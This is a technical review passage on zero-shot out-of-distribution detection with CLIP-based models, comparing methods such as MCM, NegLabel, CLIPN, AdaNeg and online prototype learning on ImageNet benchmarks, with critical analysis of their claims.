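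Across 25 pretrained encoders, those whose features classified known pictures better also tended to detect unseen classes better, without text or fine-tuning. Among the CLIP models, classification accuracy explained at least 92% of the variation in AUROC in each of four tests. This supports the view that the quality of the image features matters most. Larger training sets didn't always produce better features, though. When Adaloglou and colleagues compared only encoders of the ViT-B/16 size, the ranking of the pretraining methods differed between tests.

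The nearest-picture score and the class-name score both depend on the same image features, so manipulating those features can defeat both. Adaloglou and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 pictures so that their features matched those of a CIFAR-100 picture, for example making a deer's features match an apple's. The AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.503 for the nearest-picture score and from 0.942 to 0.495 for the class-name score.

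### Mechanisms and image-only baselines

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, set out to explain why such detectors work and whether they beat detectors that use only images. The version they studied adds M texts for things outside the known list, such as "an unrelated object", to MCM's denominator:

S = exp(s_max / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here j runs over all K + M texts, but s_max is still the highest cosine with a known class. A picture that matches the added texts well gets a lower score.

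They describe three regularities in CLIP's feature space. First, pictures of known classes are usually closest to the text for their own class. Second, their highest similarity to any known class tends to be higher than that of pictures of unseen classes, although the two distributions overlap. Third, comparing a picture's similarity to the known classes with its similarity to the added texts separates the two groups better than using similarity to the known classes alone.

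These regularities describe how the detector succeeds more than they explain why. The first is the condition for CLIP to classify well, and the other two restate, as averages, that the scores separate known from unseen pictures. The reported average similarity of known pictures to their own class text, about 0.51, is also puzzling because it is far above the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Ming and colleagues observed for CLIP's cosine similarities.

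Lee and colleagues compared their detector with image-only detectors, using ImageNet-1K and the same four test sets as Ming and colleagues. With CLIP-B, their detector had an average FPR95 of 32.9% and an AUROC of 0.926. The best image-only baseline, maximum logit on a ResNet-50, had 52.6% and 0.877. On Textures, the two kinds of detector had nearly the same FPR95, with 47.4% for CLIP-B and 47.0% for the temperature-based detector of Liang, Li and Srikant.

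They conclude that text gives the detector access to meaning that image-only methods lack. But the baseline networks had trained only on ImageNet-1K, so the comparison changed the text, the pretraining and the score all at once. Their formal claim, that an image-text detector does at least as well as the worse of an image-only detector and a text-only one, is also very weak. A text-only detector can do no better than chance because it doesn't use the image, so the claim would hold for almost any detector.

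The comparison of different image-text models is more informative about pretraining. With the same ViT-B/16 design and the same texts, OpenAI's CLIP had an AUROC of 0.926, while a version trained on five times as much data (two billion captioned images) had 0.908. The extra data therefore didn't improve detection at this model size. The larger CLIP-L reached 0.934.

Together, the results of Lee and colleagues and those of Ming and colleagues give a rough estimate of what each change contributes. All three detectors below use a ViT-B/16 image encoder and are evaluated on the same four test sets. The averages are calculated from the individual results.

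| Pretraining | Score | Text at test time | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | Energy | No | 54.6% | 0.828 |
| CLIP, with a linear layer trained on ImageNet-1K | Energy | No | 35.9% | 0.923 |
| CLIP | Softmax over known and added texts | Yes | 32.9% | 0.926 |

Moving to CLIP's encoder while keeping the energy score raised the AUROC by 9.5 percentage points. Replacing the trained layer and its score with text added only 0.3 points but removed the need for labelled ImageNet pictures. The first step both broadened the training data and added captions. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train the same encoder on the same pictures with and without captions.

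## Limits of class names as reference points in image-text models

Fort and colleagues found that CLIP detects unseen classes much better when given their names, but users rarely know which new classes will appear. Later researchers therefore looked for names, or substitutes for them, that work without this knowledge.

An early method, ZOC, trains a caption generator to propose names for what a picture shows, then adds them to the list of known class names. On CIFAR-10, with some classes held out as unseen, this raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93. But ZOC doesn't scale well. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known ones, its average FPR95 was 85%, about twice that of maximum concept matching (MCM), which uses only the known names. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the ImageNet result and proposes a simpler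 method, NegLabel, which adds thousands of ready-made words to the list.

### Words far from the known classes

NegLabel chooses its words before it sees any pictures:

1. Collect tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet.
2. Pass each word and each known class name through CLIP's text encoder.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each word and every known class name.
4. Keep the 10,000 words that are furthest from the known names. These are the negative labels.

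For the distance in the last step, Jiang and colleagues use the 5th percentile of a word's distances to the class names. If they used the distance to the closest name, a single unusual class could exclude too many words. With 1,000 classes, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance to the 50th-closest name, so a word that means nearly the same as two or three known classes can still be included in the list.

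The detection score is the share of probability that goes to the known classes:

S = Σ_known exp(s_k / τ) / [ Σ_known exp(s_k / τ) + Σ_negative exp(s_j / τ) ]

Here s is the cosine between the picture and a name, and τ is 0.01. Fort and colleagues used the same formula with the true names of the unseen classes. Because the numerator sums over all the known classes, a husky's score does not drop when it also resembles a malamute, as it would under MCM.

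Ten thousand poor matches can add up to a large sum, and a few words may match a picture of a known class by accident. NegLabel therefore splits the words into 100 groups of 100, computes the score separately with each group, and averages the results. Suppose "cat" is the only known class that matters and every negative word has a cosine of 0.18 with the picture, except where the table gives a different value.

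| Picture | Cosine with "cat" | Score, all words together | Score, averaged over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.995 |
| Cat, with one negative word at 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.987 |
| Fern | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Dog | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.968 |
| Dog, with the word "dog" at 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.958 |

Without groups, one accidental match gives the second cat a lower score than the unnamed dog. Averaging over groups corrects the order, but it also makes a single correct name nearly useless, since adding "dog" lowers the dog's score only from 0.968 to 0.958. The fern scores low even though no word describes it, because it matches "cat" barely better than it matches everything else. NegLabel therefore relies more on comparing the known names with many other words than on naming the new object.

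Jiang and colleagues explain the value of a large collection with a simplified model in which each word either matches a picture or doesn't, independently of the others. If each word matches pictures of known classes 2% of the time and pictures of unseen classes 3% of the time, a detector that counts matches would have an FPR95 of about 31% with 1,000 words and almost zero with 10,000. Real words overlap in meaning, so adding more helps less than the model predicts and eventually hurts. The next table compares the AUROC for the furthest words with that for words chosen at random.

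| Number of negative words | Furthest from the known names | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.532 | 0.903 |
| 1,000 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| 10,000 | 0.942 | 0.920 |
| 50,000 | 0.927 | 0.922 |

The 100 furthest words do little better than chance because they are just as far from the unseen pictures as from the known ones. Choosing words by distance helps only once the list is long enough to include words that describe something in the test pictures. Even random words beat MCM's 0.908 if there are enough of them.

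With 10,000 selected words, FPR95 averaged 25.4% across ImageNet's four usual test sets, compared with 43.9% for MCM. Most of the extra computation happens in advance, and comparing each picture with the words takes about a millisecond. FPR95 ranged from 1.9% on the plant photographs of iNaturalist to 43.6% on Textures. The plants were probably unusually easy because WordNet contains many plant names and ImageNet has relatively few plant classes.

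### When a novel concept fits none of the words

A picture that matches neither the known names nor the negative words can still get a low score, as the fern does. A picture is harder to detect when it matches a known name fairly well and no negative word better, like the dog in the example. NegLabel's selection rule makes this more likely for unseen classes that resemble many known ones. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so the name of a missing breed would be close to too many of them to be chosen as a negative word.

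NegLabel is weaker on near-OOD data, with an average AUROC of 0.752 on SSB-hard and NINCO compared with 0.949 on the benchmark's far-OOD sets. Its near-OOD score is much better than MCM's 0.601, but well below the 0.822 that an ordinary ResNet-50 achieved on the same two datasets in 2023.

Adding words closer to the known classes can make detection worse. Lee and colleagues, whose detector also adds texts for things outside the known list, tried including broad category names among those texts, such as "a photo of a pet" when the known classes were pet breeds. Detection became considerably worse, and the same happened with foods, birds and dog breeds. A picture of a beagle matches both "pet" and "beagle", so the extra text takes probability away from the known class. Useful negative words must match new classes similar to the known ones without matching the known ones themselves, and the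 known names alone aren't enough to identify such words.

### "No" prompts

CLIPN avoids choosing words for unknown things by comparing a picture with two texts for each known class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo without a cat". Ordinary CLIP can't make this comparison reliably. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that CLIP's similarity scores for dog pictures largely overlapped across positive and negative texts about dogs and cats.

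They therefore added a second text encoder for the "no" texts. It starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder and is trained on three million captioned pictures, while the image encoder and the original text encoder stay fixed. Learned vectors can replace the handwritten words "a photo without". For picture i and caption j, the probability that the "no" text fits better is

q_ij = exp(v_i · n_j / τ) / [ exp(v_i · t_j / τ) + exp(v_i · n_j / τ) ]

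where v_i is the picture's feature vector, t_j the caption's and n_j that of its "no" version. Training pushes q_ij towards 0 when the caption belongs to the picture and towards 1 when it belongs to another picture. A second loss pushes each caption and its "no" version apart.

At test time, CLIPN computes the usual class probabilities p_k and combines them with the "no" probabilities q_k:

p_unknown = 1 − Σ_k (1 − q_k) p_k

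Suppose CLIPN gives a picture of a dog class probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for truck and 0.1 for airplane, with "no" probabilities of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.98. Multiplying each class probability by one minus its "no" probability and adding the results gives 0.14 + 0.01 + 0.002, so p_unknown is about 0.85. CLIPN rejects the picture because p_unknown exceeds the largest class probability, 0.7. This rule needs no threshold, so the user can't control how many known pictures the detector rejects. A user who needs that control can set a threshold on p_unknown instead.

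With this score, CLIPN averaged an FPR95 of 31.1% and an AUROC of 0.931 on ImageNet. Using only the "no" probability of the best-matching class lowered the AUROC to 0.864, so how CLIPN combines the probabilities matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues compare their result with an FPR95 of 42.7% for MCM, but they took that figure from Ming and colleagues, who used different CLIP weights. On CLIPN's own image encoder, maximum logit was the best simple score, with an FPR95 of 52.5% and an AUROC of 0.888.

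NegLabel later did better than CLIPN on average without any training, though CLIPN remained slightly ahead on Places and Textures. Miyai and colleagues consider CLIPN's extra training resource-intensive and hard to scale, but note that the trained model then works across many subjects without examples from them.

### Adapting the negative labels to test images

NegLabel and CLIPN fix their reference points before use, while AdaNeg (Zhang and Zhang, 2024) updates them as the detector runs. A word list chosen in advance may poorly match the unseen classes that appear, so AdaNeg stores features of test images that look unfamiliar and builds new negative prototypes from them. It then adds a score based on these prototypes to NegLabel's score.

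*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combination lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 25.4% to 18.9%. The near-OOD AUROC rose only from 0.752 to 0.767, but with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it rose from 0.706 to 0.846.

Hu and colleagues argue that AdaNeg corrects only part of the problem, because it adapts the negative prototypes but still represents the known classes by their names. They consider text vectors poor substitutes for image prototypes, however well the text is worded.

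### The modality gap

CLIP puts pictures and texts in one feature space, but they occupy separate regions of it, known as the modality gap. Even a picture and its correct class name typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. CLIP's training loss doesn't penalise this directly, because its softmax depends only on the differences between cosine similarities.

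To find out what ideal prototypes would look like, Hu and colleagues imagined having labelled pictures of every class. Let z_i be the features of picture i, y(i) its class and w_c a unit-length prototype for class c. The best prototypes minimise

L = −Σ_i ln [ exp(z_i · w_y(i) / κ) / Σ_c exp(z_i · w_c / κ) ]

where κ is a temperature. Setting the gradient to zero, subject to the unit length, shows that each best prototype points in the direction of

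Σ_(i in c) (1 − π_ic) z_i − Σ_(i not in c) π_ic z_i

Here π_ic is the probability of class c for picture i, computed from the prototypes. Each prototype is a weighted sum of image features, so it lies in their span, the set of all weighted sums of those features.

A text vector r_c need not lie in that span. Split it into a part inside the span, a_c, and a part at right angles to it. Only a_c can contribute to the dot product with the best prototype, and that product can't exceed the length of a_c. Since both vectors have length one,

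‖r_c − w_c‖² = 2 − 2 r_c · w_c ≥ 2(1 − ‖a_c‖)

If the image features span a plane in three dimensions and the text vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8), with the last coordinate pointing out of the plane, then a_c has length 0.6. The squared distance to the best prototype is at least 0.8, wherever in the plane that prototype lies.

The bound is zero when the text vector lies in the span of the image features, which it always does if those features span the whole space. This may well be the normal case, because the CLIP model in most of these tests has 512 feature dimensions. 512 images with linearly independent features are enough to span the space, and ImageNet has more than a million images. Hu and colleagues don't measure how much of the text vectors lies outside the span, so their theorem doesn't establish that the gap is unavoidable for a large dataset.

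Text vectors can be poor prototypes even when the bound is zero, because two vectors can lie in the same span and still be far apart. A positive bound doesn't prove that text vectors detect badly, because the part of a text vector outside the span is at right angles to every image feature used to define the span, and so doesn't affect those pictures' scores. In the example, the picture (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 0.6 with the text vector, whatever the text vector's third coordinate is. The part outside the span can matter only if it leaves some classes with a shorter vector inside the span than others, or if new pictures have features outside the span. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether replacing text vectors helps.

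### Prototypes learned from a stream of test images

Hu and colleagues start with the text vectors of the known names and NegLabel's 10,000 words, then move them towards image features as test pictures arrive:

1. Compute the original NegLabel score of the new picture.
2. If the score is at least 0.95, use the picture to update the known-class prototypes. If it is at most 0.05, use it to update the negative ones. Otherwise, leave all the prototypes unchanged.
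3. Add (η/κ)(P_c − π_c) z to each prototype in the chosen group and scale it back to length one. P_c is the probability from the original text vectors and π_c the probability from the current prototypes.
4. Score the picture with NegLabel's formula, using the updated prototypes.

The step size η is 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of pictures that have updated the group so far, and κ is 0.05. Suppose the text vectors give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the current prototypes give it 0.6. The first accepted picture would add 0.6z to the cat prototype, while the 10,000th would add 0.006z.

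Hu and colleagues present a proof that the average loss approaches that of the best fixed prototypes as the stream gets longer. This loss measures agreement with CLIP's own predictions, which can be wrong. The proof also uses a property of projections onto convex sets, but the surface of a sphere isn't convex.

The table shows ImageNet results. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four usual test sets, and the last is the average over SSB-hard and NINCO.

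| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | AUROC, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9% | 0.908 | 0.601 |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 0.942 | 0.752 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 18.9% | 0.967 | 0.767 |
| Online prototypes | 12.8% | 0.978 | 0.858 |

Online prototypes achieved an FPR95 of 12.79% and an AUROC of 97.75%. The near-OOD gain is more impressive, because earlier changes to the negative labels had improved near-OOD results much less. But on NINCO, the cleaner of the two near-OOD sets, the FPR95 was still 50.6%. The AUROC was 88.0%, slightly below the 88.9% that *In or Out?* reported in 2023 for a network trained only on ImageNet-1K, although that study averaged over classes.

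The method also learns, without labels, from the pictures of unseen classes it is supposed to detect, so closing the modality gap may not be the main reason for the improvement. Hu and colleagues tested a version that starts from MCM, has no negative prototypes and updates only those for known classes. It raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.921 and lowered the FPR95 from 43.9% to 30.5%, so image-based prototypes for known classes help. The full method had a larger AUROC gain, 0.035 over NegLabel, and part of that probably comes from learning what pictures of unseen classes look like.

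### What reliance on a stream costs

A detector that learns from its inputs gives the same picture different scores at different times. A threshold that accepts 95% of pictures from known classes at the start may not do so later, and checking it requires labelled pictures from those classes. The first pictures also benefit little from the learning, because the prototypes have barely moved from the text vectors, yet they influence the scores of later pictures the most.

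Mistakes can also enter the prototypes. If NegLabel gives a picture of a dog a score above 0.95, the method uses it to update the known-class prototypes, which may move the "cat" prototype towards dogs. The method always selects pictures by their original NegLabel scores, so errors in the prototypes can't affect later selections, but the method can't correct a wrong score either. The risk is particularly high for near-OOD classes, where NegLabel is weakest.

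Hu and colleagues tested whether the order of the pictures matters. The average FPR95 was 12.8% with known and unseen pictures mixed at random, 13.3% with all the known ones first and 13.8% with all the unseen ones first. They also ran the four unseen datasets one after another, in four different orders, without resetting the prototypes, and the FPR95 stayed between 12.6% and 13.5%. So the method still worked well when the kind of unseen picture changed, at least when each kind appeared in large numbers.

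The tests don't cover a stream in which unseen classes are rare. ImageNet has 50,000 validation pictures and three of the unseen sets have about 10,000 each, so in those tests roughly one picture in six is from an unseen class. If only one in a thousand were, the negative prototypes would adapt much more slowly, and the known pictures that NegLabel wrongly rejects could outnumber the unseen ones.

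The method needs only modest computing resources. Excluding the encoder, scoring all four test sets took 107 seconds on one GPU, compared with 193 seconds for AdaNeg, and the prototypes used half as much memory.

### Prompt wording and image noise

A detector that uses class names also depends on how the user phrases them. Lee and colleagues replaced the texts for known classes with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, but kept the texts for unknown things the same. Detection tended to get worse as the new texts got further from the originals in CLIP's feature space, with a correlation of about −0.42 between distance and change in AUROC. Distance explains only about 18% of the variation (0.42² = 0.18), so a user can't reliably predict from it how much a new wording will change AUROC.

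The texts for unknown things also affect detection. Texts of moderate length worked best for detecting iNaturalist pictures, while longer texts could make detection of Textures worse. Wording that suits one kind of unseen class may therefore work poorly for another.

Noise in the pictures reduced performance less. Lee and colleagues applied several types of noise and blur, at increasing strength, to both known and unseen pictures. The AUROC stayed nearly level for Gaussian noise and most types of blur, but fell more noticeably for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

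Lee and colleagues conclude that these detectors are robust to image noise but fragile when the text changes. The two results are hard to compare because no common scale relates a blurred picture to a reworded sentence. A paraphrase also changes the reference point for every picture, while noise changes one picture at a time. Lee and colleagues also describe the detectors as vulnerable to typing errors and deliberate manipulation of the text, but their text experiments varied the length and vocabulary of the prompts and tested neither.

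### Fine-tuning the encoder or the prompts

If labelled pictures of the known classes are available, a user can fine-tune CLIP instead of relying on class names alone, but this doesn't necessarily improve detection. Jiang and colleagues trained the last two blocks of CLIP's image encoder and a new output layer on ImageNet. The table gives averages over the usual four test sets.

| Model | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
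|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no training | MCM | 43.9% | 0.908 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 69.6% | 0.816 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | ViM | 50.2% | 0.878 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 42.2% | 0.910 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Energy | 39.9% | 0.915 |

Only the nearest-neighbour and energy scores beat the untrained model, and not by much. Ming and colleagues had obtained an FPR95 of 35.9% with the energy score by training just an output layer on the same type of encoder. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but they are consistent with Adaloglou and colleagues' finding that it's often better to leave CLIP's encoder fixed. Fine-tuning may weaken features that only a new class would need.

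Prompt learning instead replaces the words around a class name with vectors learned from pictures and leaves the encoders unchanged. Miyai and colleagues describe detection with a few labelled pictures, usually 1 to 16 per class, as the most active area of research on CLIP-based detectors. One such method, LoCoOp, pushes the text vectors of known classes away from parts of the pictures that don't show the class, such as backgrounds. Hu and colleagues list an average FPR95 of 28.7% for LoCoOp, compared with 43.9% for MCM.

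LAPT starts from NegLabel's words and learns prompts for both the known classes and the negative labels. It lowered the average FPR95 only from 25.4% to 23.4%, but raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.752 to 0.826. Learned prompts also lowered the online method's FPR95 from 12.8% to 10.2%. Better text vectors evidently help as a starting point, even when the detector later replaces them with image-based prototypes.

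### New styles and specialised subjects

A detector should accept a sketch of a known object even if the user expected photographs. Jiang and colleagues therefore replaced the known ImageNet photographs with other pictures of ImageNet classes, and Hu and colleagues repeated most of these tests. The unseen pictures stayed the same. The table shows the average FPR95.

| Known pictures | MCM | NegLabel | AdaNeg with NegLabel | Online prototypes |
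|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 43.9% | 25.4% | 18.9% | 12.8% |
| Sketches | 70.1% | 27.4% | 12.8% | 10.7% |
| Art, toys and other renditions | 76.7% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies | 80.9% | 43.2% | 35.3% | 21.0% |

MCM became much worse in every case, while NegLabel hardly changed on sketches. Jiang and colleagues attribute NegLabel's stability to its sum over known classes, which may stay high even when CLIP splits a sketch's score among several of them.

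The two adaptive methods did better on sketches than on ordinary photographs, which is suspicious because all the known pictures in this test are sketches and the unseen ones come from the usual photograph collections. A method that learns from the stream can use that difference to separate the groups without learning anything about the classes. A fairer test would include sketches and photographs in both groups.

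Class names can work only if CLIP learned during pretraining what the named things look like, and it may not have done so for specialised subjects. Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether CLIPN would work on medical or satellite images, because CLIP itself is still poorly understood there. A rare tumour, for example, may have a precise name that hardly ever appears in captions. The text vector for that name would then be a poor prototype, even if the image encoder could distinguish the tumour.

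### Choosing better texts while the detector runs

Recent methods also try to improve the negative texts themselves. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) statistically corrects the bias from words that NegLabel's distance rule treats as negative although they fit known classes. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, the correction lowered NegLabel's average FPR95 from 25.4% to 22.3% and raised the AUROC from 0.942 to 0.945, without learning from the test stream.

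In *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed list of negative words covers the space of possible concepts only thinly. Their method, CoEvo, uses the test images to search for more suitable negative words and updates a set of image prototypes at the same time. It then adjusts how heavily the text and image prototypes are weighted in the score. On ImageNet, they report an AUROC 1.33% higher than strong negative-label methods and an FPR95 45.98% lower. The second figure must be a relative reduction, because NegLabel's FPR95 was only about 25%.

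In *ANTS* (2025), a multimodal language model, which processes both images and text, reasons about test images to shape the negative texts. Such a model could describe a new object that no word on a fixed list fits. But generating descriptions takes far more computation than comparing an image with stored word vectors, and a description that also fits a known class would cause the same problem as "pet" did for the beagle.
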